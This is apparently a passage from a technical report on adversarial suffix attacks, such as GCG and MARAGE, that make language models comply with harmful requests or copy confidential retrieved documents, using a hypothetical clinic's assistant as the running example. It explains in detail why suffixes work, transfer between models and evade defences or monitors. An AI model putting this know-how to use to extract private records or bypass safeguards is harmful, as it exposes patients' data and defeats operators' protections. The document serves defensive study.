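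A possible objection is that models can learn to refuse without any safety training. The LessWrong forum post *base llms refuse too* tested three models without chat training on 100 harmful requests. They refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Two of the three learned from text collected after ChatGPT's release, which may have included its refusals, but the third, LLaMA 1, learned from earlier text and still refused about half. A commenter found that Pythia-12B, which learned from the same public text collection as GPT-J, refused 13%.

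GPT-J and OPT may therefore have some tendency to refuse harmful requests. But repeating an ordinary web page isn't harmful, so this tendency is unlikely to explain why the plain command did so badly on GPT-J, or why MARAGE did so much better. Safety-trained models copied readily in Qi and colleagues' tests, so refusal did little to prevent copying there either.

Refusal matters more if the clinic's system prompt tells the model to keep the notes confidential. The model may then refuse a plain request, and a suffix has to overcome that refusal as well as start the copying. MARAGE did both on Llama-3 with almost no loss of success. The suffix may not have worked by pushing the model along $v$, though, because refusing because of an instruction may work differently inside the model from refusing to help with a crime.

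Wang and colleagues tested this difference directly. Removing the safety direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, even when the prompt included an instruction to refuse them. But when the instruction was to refuse every request, including harmless ones, even five directions computed from such general refusals could not reliably control the model's behaviour. The clinic's instruction to keep case notes secret is much narrower, but it may be closer to a general refusal than to a safety refusal, because it also requires the model to withhold something harmless.

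Refusals for different reasons seem to have something in common. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Removing the safety direction largely stopped safety refusals, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Yet adding any of the 11 directions made models refuse more often in general, and removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets weakened every kind of refusal. A suffix that pushes against safety refusals might therefore weaken a confidentiality instruction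 somewhat without disabling it.

*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on copying. It covers attacks on system prompts and retrieved documents across 11 open models. In one experiment, the researchers moved a model's activations along an internal direction related to leakage. This changed both how much the model leaked and a risk score computed before the model began its answer. The leakage direction may partly overlap with refusal, since a model that refuses a request for its context doesn't leak it. But it concerns the behaviour the clinic is worried about, so it is a better starting point than $v$ for explaining what a MARAGE suffix does.

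## Suffixes dominate what the model attends to

The refusal direction describes where a suffix moves the model's activations, but it doesn't explain how a few odd tokens can move them so far. The activation that matters is that of the prompt's last token, which comes after the suffix because chat software adds its own tokens to the end of the user's text. The suffix must change the activations of those added tokens before it can change the first word of the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced this step, mainly in Gemma2-2B, in the same study in which they measured universality.

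### How a suffix reaches the answer

Most of the calculations inside a language model treat each token separately. Attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every token $j$ up to and including $i$, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

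$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Every token also supplies a vector $v_j$, computed from its own activation. The head adds these vectors up in proportion to their weights, and the layer adds the result to the activation at position $i$:

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Both sums stop at $i$, so no token receives information from later tokens. In the clinic's prompt, the suffix comes after the case notes and the patient's question, so it can receive information from both but can't change their activations, only those of the tokens that follow it.

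The adversarial suffix comes just before the end of the chat template, the fixed set of markers that show the model where each turn begins and ends. The template usually has one marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activation at the template's last token.

Safety training seems to rely heavily on these few positions. When *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* removed the closing template tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2-7B. Some of that drop could come from the unfamiliar format. But the same study found that activations at the end of the user's text mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token mostly reflected whether the model would refuse it.

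Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested the role of the template without removing it. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the behaviour changes. The team paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length, and copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one. For an activation $r$, the effect is

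$$\mathrm{IE} = P(\text{comply} \mid \text{harmful request},\ r \text{ replaced}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{harmful request})$$

If the replacement raised the probability of complying from 0.02 to 0.62, for instance, the effect would be 0.60. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, replacing activations at the template tokens generally had a larger effect than replacing those at the request. Although the template is the same for every request, by that point the activations at its tokens contain information from the whole prompt.

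The pattern extends to newer models, including DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Partway through a model's answer, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones much better than activations at the answer's own words.

### Blocking the route

Ben-Tov and colleagues first used attention knockout, which sets chosen attention weights to zero while the model runs. When they blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed.

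That result is less informative than it sounds. Only the template tokens come between the suffix and the answer. If they receive no information from the suffix, the model computes its first word almost as if the suffix weren't there, and a safety-trained model usually refuses a plain harmful request. Once it has begun to refuse, it tends to continue.

Next, the researchers kept the block in place but forced the answer to begin with an agreeable phrase. The model no longer had to choose between agreeing and refusing at the first word, and the later words of the answer could still receive information directly from the suffix. Most of the attacks still failed. So besides making the first few words agreeable, the suffix leaves something at the template tokens that the model needs to keep complying.

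A knockout can also make an attack fail by damaging the model, which wasn't trained with such gaps in its attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore ran the reverse test, copying activations at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, which general damage would be unlikely to cause. Some success was to be expected because the first word of the answer depends directly on the last template token, but for an attack to succeed, the rest of the answer also had to comply.

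Together, the two tests show that a GCG suffix works largely through a few tokens, and that the state of those tokens is often enough to cause a jailbreak. They don't show why some suffixes work better than others.

### The dominance score

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output at the template tokens came from each part of the prompt. The output $o$ is a sum over tokens, so one can split it into a part from the suffix, a part from the instruction and a part from everything else. The dominance score of a part $o_T$ is its share of the total, measured along the direction of the total:

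$$D_T = \frac{\langle o_T, o \rangle}{\|o\|^2}$$

Suppose that the activations have only two dimensions and the total output at a template token is $(4,0)$. The suffix contributes $(3,1)$, the instruction $(0.5,-1)$ and the other tokens $(0.5,0)$. The squared length of the total is 16, so the scores are

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{3 \times 4 + 1 \times 0}{16} = 0.75, \qquad D_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{0.5 \times 4 - 1 \times 0}{16} = 0.125$$

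The other tokens also score 0.125, so the scores add up to 1, as they always do. A part that points against the total has a negative score. The second coordinates of the suffix and the instruction cancel out, so they don't count towards either score.

The dominance score measures a token's influence better than attention weights alone because it also accounts for the token's vector $v_j$. A token can receive most of a head's attention weight and still have a low score if its vector is short or points in an unhelpful direction.

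GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other suffixes. Position alone doesn't explain the difference, because the other suffixes were in the same place in the prompt. GCG's loss has no term for attention, so dominating the template tokens seems to be an effective way to make an agreeable opening more likely.

### Dominance and universality

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that more universal suffixes tended to have higher dominance scores, plausibly because a dominant suffix leaves the instruction with less influence. If 75% of the attention output comes from the suffix and 12.5% from the instruction, replacing a question about fraud with one about weapons changes only a small part of what reaches the template tokens. A less dominant suffix would depend more on the instruction it was tuned on.

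The correlation could arise because strong suffixes have some other property that also raises their dominance scores. But when the researchers changed GCG to favour dominance during the search, its suffixes became more universal, at best by five times, with no extra computation. This is good evidence that dominance contributes to universality. Ball and colleagues had similar but smaller success when they rewarded movement away from the refusal direction.

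The two findings may describe the same process at different stages. Dominance measures how much of the update at the template tokens comes from the suffix, regardless of direction, while the push measures how far the activation moves away from refusal. A suffix could dominate the template tokens and still leave the model inclined to refuse if its contribution didn't point away from refusal.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their content seems to warrant. Punctuation marks and the marker at the start of a prompt are often sinks too. The suffix sinks' contributions reduce the model's alignment with refusal a little at each layer. Strengthening the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These figures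 are the extremes across several models and attacks, so typical effects are presumably smaller.

The suffix's influence also differs between heads, and a single total can hide this. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) divided the heads that respond to harmful requests into two groups and calculated how much the original request and the text added by the attack each contributed to every head's activation. The request affected both groups about equally. The added text lowered the activation of one group by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the other by about the same amount. Refusal depends on the suppressed heads, while the others still responded to signs of harm. A jailbroken model's activations may therefore contain a usable warning signal even when the model complies.

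### Does the request lose attention?

If the suffix gains influence, another part of the prompt must lose it. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests with four open models. They measured how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to the harmful request, as a fraction of the attention it paid without a suffix. On Gemma2-9B, the median fraction across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end.

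The initial drop to 0.8 occurs because attention weights add up to 1, so any extra text takes a share. The further drop came while GCG was improving the suffix, so more text alone can't explain it. The team found the same decline with two other kinds of jailbreak, one that wraps the request in a persuasive scenario and one that puts many examples of compliance before the request.

An attack can succeed without this shift in attention, however. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) used GCG to tune strings placed before the request. These prefixes worked about as well as suffixes. On 100 harmful requests, they succeeded 35% of the time with Llama-2-7B, compared with 40% for suffixes, and 60% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 45%. Successful suffixes drew more of the attention from the answer's opening words in the later layers, as in Ben-Tov and colleagues' work.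 With successful prefixes, the request kept more of that attention than the prefix did at most layers.

The order of the tokens may explain this. A string placed before the request can change the request's own activations, so the string may still influence the model when it attends to the request. A suffix can't do this because it comes after the request. The comparison isn't exact, because Eddoubi and colleagues measured average attention weights at the words of the answer, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions at the template tokens. But it suggests that dominance is a better explanation for suffixes than for optimised strings in general. A monitor that checked only for heavy attention to the end of the query could miss an attack placed at the beginning.

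### Suppressing the suffix's influence

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned their finding into a defence. The software running the model has no way to identify the suffix in a query, so the defence applies to all of the user's text. It scales down the strongest contributions from that text to the template tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. This should have little effect on ordinary queries, because their influence is less concentrated, and the researchers report only a minimal loss of ordinary performance. With the defence in place, only 9% to 24% of their attack prompts still worked.

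This is a large reduction for a method that requires no retraining, but an attacker who can send many queries may still succeed. At a 9% success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 61% chance of at least one success. Attempts with similar suffixes aren't independent, so the actual chance would probably be lower.

Hu, Chen and Ho proposed a simpler defence that sharpens the model's attention. It divides the attention scores by a number $T$ smaller than 1 before converting them into weights. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 would normally get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With $T = 0.5$, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. They hoped this would make the harmful request stand out more, so that the model would refuse it.

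On attack prompts that had all succeeded without a defence, sharpening reduced the success rate to 51% on average, ranging from 28% on Gemma2-9B to 75% on Mistral-7B. GPT-4 also compared the models' answers to 805 ordinary prompts with those of an older OpenAI model, and sharpening lowered the models' win rate from 83.2% to 80.7%. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters the query, reduced the attack success rate to 29%, but it lowered the win rate to 66.1%.

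Sharpening could also backfire, since it strengthens whatever already has the highest scores, which may be the suffix. Hu, Chen and Ho expect this to do little harm, because a model that stops attending to the harmful request will probably give an answer that is no use to the attacker. That argument doesn't apply to the clinic, because someone trying to extract case notes succeeds if the model prints them, even if it ignores the question about coughs.

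Operators can use either defence only if they control how the model runs. If the clinic hosts an open model on its own servers, its engineers could modify the attention calculation, but this might slow the model down because fast inference software usually avoids storing individual attention weights. If the clinic sends its prompts to a closed model, it receives only text and cannot see or change the model's attention. The provider could add such a defence for all its customers, but the clinic would have to trust that it works or test it from outside.

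An attacker may also adapt to the defence. The published success rates for Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence come from suffixes tuned on undefended models. A suffix tuned with the defence switched on might spread its influence over more tokens and heads, so that no single contribution stood out. Hu, Chen and Ho ran GCG against models with sharpened attention and report that this defence held up well, particularly on models that are easier to jailbreak. A stronger search method than GCG might do better, though.

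### From harmful requests to copied documents

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied only harmful requests, so we don't know whether a suffix that makes the model copy case notes works in the same way. Some of the mechanism should carry over, because a leakage suffix also stands just before the template tokens and can affect the first word of the answer only through them. The leakage risk score in *The Model's Tell*, which comes from activations computed before the answer begins, suggests that the model's state at this point carries some information about whether it will copy.

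But copying can't depend on the suffix dominating throughout the answer. A jailbreak may succeed because the model attends less to the request. To reproduce a case note, however, the model has to take each word from the note, so the retrieved text must keep a strong influence on the output. If a suffix dominates at all, it probably does so at the start, when it gets the model to repeat earlier text, and the notes must then become the main influence.

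The MARAGE results also show that the attack doesn't depend on chat-template tokens. MARAGE worked well on GPT-J and OPT, which had no chat template of their own. Without a template, the model can compute the first word of its response from the last token of the suffix, so the suffix doesn't need to influence any tokens in between. A defence that protected only the template tokens would have no effect in this case.

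Repeating the knockout with a MARAGE suffix on a chat model such as Llama-3 could settle much of this. Researchers would block attention from the suffix to the template tokens, force the answer to begin with the first few words of the retrieved document, and check whether the model kept copying. If it did, the suffix would matter mainly for starting the copy. If it stopped, continued copying would depend on something the suffix supplies through the template tokens, as in the jailbreaks.

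Even a positive result might leave the clinic exposed to requests in ordinary English to repeat the context. The defence weakens unusually strong contributions, and these requests may not produce any. Requests like these already made GPT-5.1 leak on most queries. The defence could also reduce the quality of the clinic's normal answers more than the published tests suggest, because a patient's question is short compared with the hundreds or thousands of tokens of retrieved text. If the defence weakens the question's influence, the assistant might summarise the notes instead of answering.

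## Why a suffix tuned on one model can work on another

An attacker without the weights of the clinic's model has to tune a suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers. Suffixes for harmful requests often fail to transfer, even between models from the same developer. MARAGE suffixes seem to transfer better, at least between open models.

### How well MARAGE suffixes transferred

Hu and colleagues tuned suffixes on the web pages in Rag-12000, then tested them on biomedical passages with six models not used in the tuning. The table lists the exact-match scores.

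| Model tested | Tuned on Llama-3-Instruct | Tuned on Llama-3-Instruct and GPT-J | Tuned on Llama-3-Instruct, GPT-J and OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (no instruction tuning) | 0.710 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-2-7B (no instruction tuning) | 0.455 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.405 | 0.655 | 0.680 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.455 | 0.625 | 0.670 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.490 | 0.595 | 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.875 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

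The suffix tuned only on Llama-3-Instruct scored 0.883 on that model, slightly less on Qwen2.5, and about half as much on the Vicuna models. Even the lower scores are well above those of a plain command to repeat the context, which scored 0.090 on Vicuna-7B and 0.220 on Mistral with the same passages. The Qwen2.5 result is harder to interpret because that model may copy readily without much help from a suffix. An older, larger Qwen model copied almost perfectly when Qi and colleagues just asked it to.

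The higher scores in the last two columns come from pooling the results of several suffixes, not from a single better one. When MARAGE tunes on several models, it keeps one shared list of numbers and converts it into the nearest tokens in each model's vocabulary. Three models produce three different strings, and the score counts a text as extracted if any of the three works. If three strings each worked on 40% of texts, independently of one another, at least one would work on $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. The actual increase on Vicuna-7B, from 0.405 to 0.680, is smaller than that. Pooling also explains how the three strings could score 0.625 on Mistral when a single string tuned on Mistral scored 0.573.

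Pooling probably can't explain all of the improvement on Llama-2. Two independent strings that each scored 0.455 would reach about 0.70 together, but the actual score was 1.000. Neither GPT-J nor this version of Llama-2 was instruction-tuned, so adding GPT-J may have produced a string that suits such models. The cause hardly matters for the clinic, since an attacker can easily send three queries instead of one.

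### Shared fragile features

One explanation of transfer comes from research on image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph, and other classifiers often mislabel the altered photograph too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers learn patterns that are informative but easy to disturb.

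They define a feature as a number $f(x)$ computed from an image $x$. If the label $y$ is $+1$ for a dog and $-1$ for a cat, a feature is useful when it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker makes the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

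Suppose the average of $y f(x)$ is 0.3 and an attacker can shift the feature by 0.5 in either direction. The average can then fall to −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training still favours using the feature because it helps classify unaltered images. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs will probably both rely on it, and a change that exploits it will then fool both.

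To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a classifier mistook each one for another class, then labelled each image as that class. The new training set looked mislabelled to a person, but a classifier trained on it did well on normal, correctly labelled images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are informative about real images. This doesn't rule out other causes, and Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher's adversarial images that don't exploit such patterns.

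*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) provides some similar evidence for text. It describes strings that cause errors across many inputs and several models. Some of the strings for "why" questions contained the word "because", presumably since that word often comes just before the answer in ordinary text. But the models had all learned from the same dataset, so it is unclear whether the strings would have worked on less closely related models.

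For copying, the shared pattern would have to be a cue that repeated text will follow. Email threads that quote earlier messages contain such cues, and most language models have probably learned some of them. This explanation is speculative. The analogy with images is also loose, because a suffix adds whole words while the image attacks make only tiny changes.

Shared features also don't easily explain why suffixes failed to transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat, which were trained on the same text. Transfer may have failed partly because the search didn't find effective suffixes for the 13B version. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes tuned on that version raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, so they couldn't be expected to work on another model.

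### Shared meaning

Hu and colleagues suggest that a MARAGE suffix has a meaning that different models represent in similar ways. They infer this, without testing it directly, from the fact that the suffixes worked on models with different vocabularies, which may split the same string into different tokens.

This is weak evidence, because different vocabularies still share many common words and word fragments. Two models may therefore read much of a suffix the same way. The joint tuning doesn't establish a shared meaning either. It uses one list of numbers for all the models, but separately trained models generally assign numbers to words in unrelated ways. The same list could therefore represent different things in each model.

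Zou and colleagues noticed that part of one of their GCG suffixes read like a rough English instruction to begin the answer the way they wanted, although the search had started from arbitrary tokens. Readable fragments seemed to be more common when they tuned on several prompts and models at once. If these suffixes work like ordinary English instructions, they should affect most models similarly, which would explain the transfer. But this was only an informal observation, and other suffixes were much less readable.

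The shared-feature and shared-meaning explanations could both be right. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), a study of image classifiers, argues that some fragile patterns look meaningless but are entangled with meaningful ones, while others are artefacts of the dataset.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether models that represent text similarly are vulnerable to the same attacks. They compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each model, they recorded its activations on 10,000 harmless prompts and linked each prompt to the 100 others with the closest activations. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of links for two models, their similarity is

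$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

Two models that agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33.

The team then gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, ten times each, and scored the answers for how harmful and helpful they were. When two models were very similar, a prompt's average score on one always predicted its success on the other well. This was also true for some pairs of dissimilar models, so similarity seems to help transfer without being necessary for it. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

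These prompts came from 33 jailbreak strategies, so the correlation isn't specific to suffixes. It also describes how well one model's results predict another's, not how often attacks transfer. The prediction could be accurate even if very few prompts worked on the second model.

### Shared training data

Zou and colleagues suggested a simpler reason for their own results. They had tuned suffixes on Vicuna, whose training data included conversations with ChatGPT, so Vicuna may share some of ChatGPT's weaknesses as well as its style of answering. The better of two suffixes tuned only on Vicuna models worked on 34.3% of harmful requests with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with GPT-4, but on 2.6% with Claude 1 and none with Claude 2.

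The same suffixes also had a 31.7% success rate on Google's PaLM-2, which Vicuna had not learned from. This is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because PaLM-2 was given eight chances to produce a harmful answer to each request and the GPT models only one. Zou and colleagues proposed a better test in which open models are trained on the outputs of other closed models, such as Claude, to see whether transfer to those models improves. They report that suffixes from models trained on Claude's outputs did best on average across several closed models, but the average doesn't show whether transfer to Claude itself improved.

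Angell and colleagues came closer to the proposed test by training one open model (the student) on another's (the target's) answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They used three pairs of models from different families, for example training Qwen2.5-14B on answers from Gemma-2-27B. To preserve the students' safety training, they also trained them on their own refusals of harmful requests, but never on the targets' responses to such requests.

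In the Gemma and Qwen pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the target. GCG suffixes tuned on the student were also more likely to work on the target than suffixes tuned on the same model before this training.

This is good evidence that training a student on a model's outputs makes attacks tuned on the student transfer to that model. The evidence that greater similarity caused the transfer is weaker, because similarity levelled off early in training and transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer. The students may instead have learned the targets' habits of phrasing, which would have made it easier to find suffixes that start a compliant answer.

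But a model trained on another's outputs doesn't acquire all of its defences. Meade and colleagues trained the base Llama-2-7B model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy refused almost every harmful request in ordinary tests, but GCG broke it within the first few steps, while Llama-2-7B-Chat was much harder to break. An attacker who tunes a suffix on such a copy may therefore find one that works only because the copy is weaker.

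### Why transfer can be one-sided

Transfer between two models may be stronger in one direction, even though their similarity is the same in both. Ball and colleagues found that GCG suffixes tuned on Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen2.5-3B much more often than suffixes tuned on Qwen2.5-3B worked on Llama-3.2-1B. Angell and colleagues compared 20 models but averaged the two directions for each pair, which would hide such a difference.

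Suffixes tuned on Llama-3.2 probably transfer to Qwen2.5 more often than the reverse because Llama-3.2 is harder to jailbreak. A suffix that works on Llama-3.2 has already overcome strong resistance, and Qwen2.5 was the easiest to jailbreak of the four models in the study. The suffixes that transferred to Qwen2.5 also tended to push it further from refusing, as successful suffixes tuned on Qwen2.5 itself did. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen2.5 to Llama-3.2 for the regression to find a reliable pattern.

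Resistance to copying is different from resistance to harmful requests, so an attacker can't assume that the same models would be good sources for a leakage suffix. In the MARAGE results, a model's own vulnerability doesn't fully predict how well a suffix transfers to it, so something about the particular pair of models must also matter. Suffixes tuned directly on the target scored 0.780 on Vicuna-7B and 0.573 on Mistral, but the suffix tuned on Llama-3-Instruct did slightly better on Mistral than on Vicuna.

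### Transfer to another retriever

An attack on a RAG system has to work on the retriever as well as the language model. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested how well queries tuned for one embedding model work with another. The tests used company emails and every pairing of three embedding models, one for the attacker and one for the retriever.

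One of the attacks, DGEA, builds queries out of odd combinations of tokens. It picks a target embedding far from the chunks it has already extracted, then searches for tokens whose combined embedding is close to that target. In the benchmark's main comparison, 61% of the chunks DGEA retrieved were new, compared with about a quarter for two attacks that write their queries in natural language. But DGEA lost much of this advantage when the retriever used a different embedding model from the attacker's, while the natural-language attacks did about equally well in both cases.

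This makes sense if embedding models represent ordinary sentences similarly but differ on strings unlike anything in normal text. It is also a reason to doubt that optimised strings in general have a meaning shared by all models. But a MARAGE suffix only has to make the language model start copying and continue, whereas a DGEA query's embedding has to be in a particular region of the retriever's embedding space.

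A MARAGE suffix might still affect retrieval differently with different retrievers, so an attacker who had checked that it left retrieval mostly unchanged with one embedding model couldn't assume the same for the clinic's.

### Conditions that favour transfer

Transfer is most likely when the suffix works strongly on the model it was tuned on, the target model is easy to attack, and the two models process text in similar ways. An attacker can increase the similarity by training an open model on the target's harmless answers. If the clinic uses a widely available model, the attacker could collect those answers from the model's provider without querying the clinic's system.

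A suffix also transfers less well if it fits the models it was tuned on too closely. In one of Zou and colleagues' experiments, transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, while the suffix kept improving slowly on the models used for tuning. The later changes probably relied on quirks that the closed models didn't share.

Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, tried to make suffixes less dependent on the question used for tuning. They gave more weight in the loss to the parts of the target answer that set its format, such as markers for numbered steps, which are similar whatever the question. They report that the resulting suffixes transferred better than GCG's to both new questions and new models. In a related test on system prompts, their suffix recovered 92% of the tokens in prompts it had not been tuned on, compared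 with 85% for a suffix tuned with the ordinary loss. This idea can't be applied directly to MARAGE, because the documents it copies have little or no fixed format in common.

Current closed models seem harder to attack with suffixes tuned on other models, since the attacks that Hofer and colleagues tuned on a small open model rarely worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A clinic that runs a popular open model is more exposed, because an attacker can download the same model and tune a suffix on it directly.

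## Why a suffix can keep the model copying a long text

A jailbreak mainly has to control the first few words of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with versions without safety training, and found that their next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of a response. Even a model without safety training looked safe when the researchers made its answer begin with a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation. Once an answer has begun with a refusal, the rest of the refusal is already likely, so training on those later words changes the model very little. Attackers benefit from the same tendency to continue as the answer began when they make a model start by agreeing.

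Copying a case note looks much harder than complying with a harmful request, because many different responses would comply but only one would be an exact copy. On web pages averaging 830 tokens, MARAGE's exact-match score with Llama-3 was 0.796. If the model's errors were independent, that would mean about one wrong token in every 3,600.

A short suffix might keep the model copying a long text by influencing it throughout the output, or it might only start the copying, after which the copied words are enough to keep it going. Hu and colleagues designed MARAGE's loss around the second idea, but they credit its success on long texts to the suffix's lasting influence. The second explanation has better support, although it can't explain every result either.

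### How copying sustains itself

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" several times in a prompt, and the probability that LLaMA-7B would complete "Answer is" with "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating sequences of random tokens had the same effect, so the text doesn't need to make sense. The effect was stronger when more of the preceding tokens matched. Models probably learn this from ordinary writing. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again.

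A case note normally appears only once in the clinic's prompt, so this kind of repetition would be weaker at first. But once the model has copied half of a note, the long run of matching tokens should make the next match more likely.

In machine translation, this can happen abruptly. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that 1.1% to 2.0% of their training examples contained a copy of the source sentence instead of a translation. The trained model gave the first word of such a copy a very low probability, but after three copied words, the rest of the sentence was almost certain to follow. These models differed from today's chatbots in design and task, so this is only an analogy. If the analogy holds for the clinic's assistant, the attacker's main obstacle is getting the assistant to copy the first few words of the note.

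### Induction heads

Researchers have identified a mechanism inside language models that could do this copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe attention heads that complete patterns of the form

$$[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

If token $B$ came right after token $A$ earlier in the text, an induction head makes $B$ more likely when $A$ appears again. The simplest version needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a retrieved note begins "Anna Berg takes 20 mg of fluoxetine", and treat each word as one token. The first head adds information about the preceding token to each activation, so the activation at "Berg" records that "Anna" came before it. When the model later outputs "Anna", the second head, which is the induction head, uses this record to attend to "Berg" and make it more likely as the next word. The same steps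 then make "takes" more likely after "Berg".

The rule works on random tokens, so a model can copy a private note that is unlike anything in its training data. The rule may also explain why the opening is the difficult part. Until the model has output some of the note, it has no copied word to match, so something else has to select the first word. Early matches can also be ambiguous, because a word like "takes" may occur in several retrieved notes. Some induction heads can reduce this ambiguity by matching several recent tokens, such as "Anna Berg takes", which probably occurs in only one note.

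Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small models, where disabling induction heads greatly reduced the use of earlier text, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) later tested copying with prompts in which a block of random tokens appeared twice in a row. Disabling one group of heads removed virtually all of the model's ability to predict the second block, and this held in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

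Exact copying also seems to be partly separate from copying meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or names. Disabling the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B ruined its copying of nonsense but left its copying of English words intact. With 32 of these heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy.

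The evidence that these heads take part in leakage is weaker. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) compared three successful extractions of a system prompt with three failed ones. In the successful cases, eight to ten heads attended strongly to each source token at the position of its copy. We would expect this if such heads did the copying, but six cases are too few to establish that they did, and the researchers did not disable the heads to check.

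They do suggest that removing the heads might prevent leakage, but this would probably be a poor defence for the clinic. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the five heads that standard tests identified as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of copying, so other heads would still do much of it. Feucht and colleagues' result suggests that the model might then leak the notes in paraphrase. Good answers also depend on these heads. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), a study of how to estimate uncertainty in RAG, researchers disabled five induction heads while models answered questions about a passage. The models became less certain and gave lower probabilities to the correct answers than when the researchers disabled five random heads.

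### Weighting the opening of the document

When Hu and colleagues removed the extra weight that MARAGE's loss gives to the first tokens of each document, the exact-match score on Llama-3 fell from 0.796 to 0.293. A milder version of the weighting scored 0.720.

Weighting early tokens more heavily may help partly by making the search easier. Without the weighting, a single suffix has to raise the probability of tens of thousands of tokens across 50 documents, and many of those tokens may require conflicting changes. The weights fell so steeply that tokens beyond the first few dozen counted for almost nothing, so the search barely optimised the suffix for the 500th token. Yet the resulting suffix usually extracted the whole page. Something other than the tuning must have kept the model copying after the first few dozen tokens, most likely the text it had already copied.

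Models under attack also often continued past the end of the document, reproducing the user's question and even the suffix, although the loss did not reward either. This too would be expected if copying sustains itself once it has started, but a suffix that works like an instruction to repeat everything could have the same result.

PLeak's failures are harder to explain. Its staged search also begins with the opening of the document, here the first 50 tokens. In one example from Hu and colleagues, PLeak made Llama-3 copy about 100 words of a web page correctly before the output turned into gibberish. That should have been more than enough for the copying to sustain itself. Hu and colleagues argue that PLeak's suffix fits the first 50 tokens too closely and that later steps of the search can't repair it. This may be right, but MARAGE also gave little weight to later tokens, so neglect of those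 tokens can't be the whole explanation. PLeak's suffix may itself disrupt later copying, for example by making odd tokens more likely.

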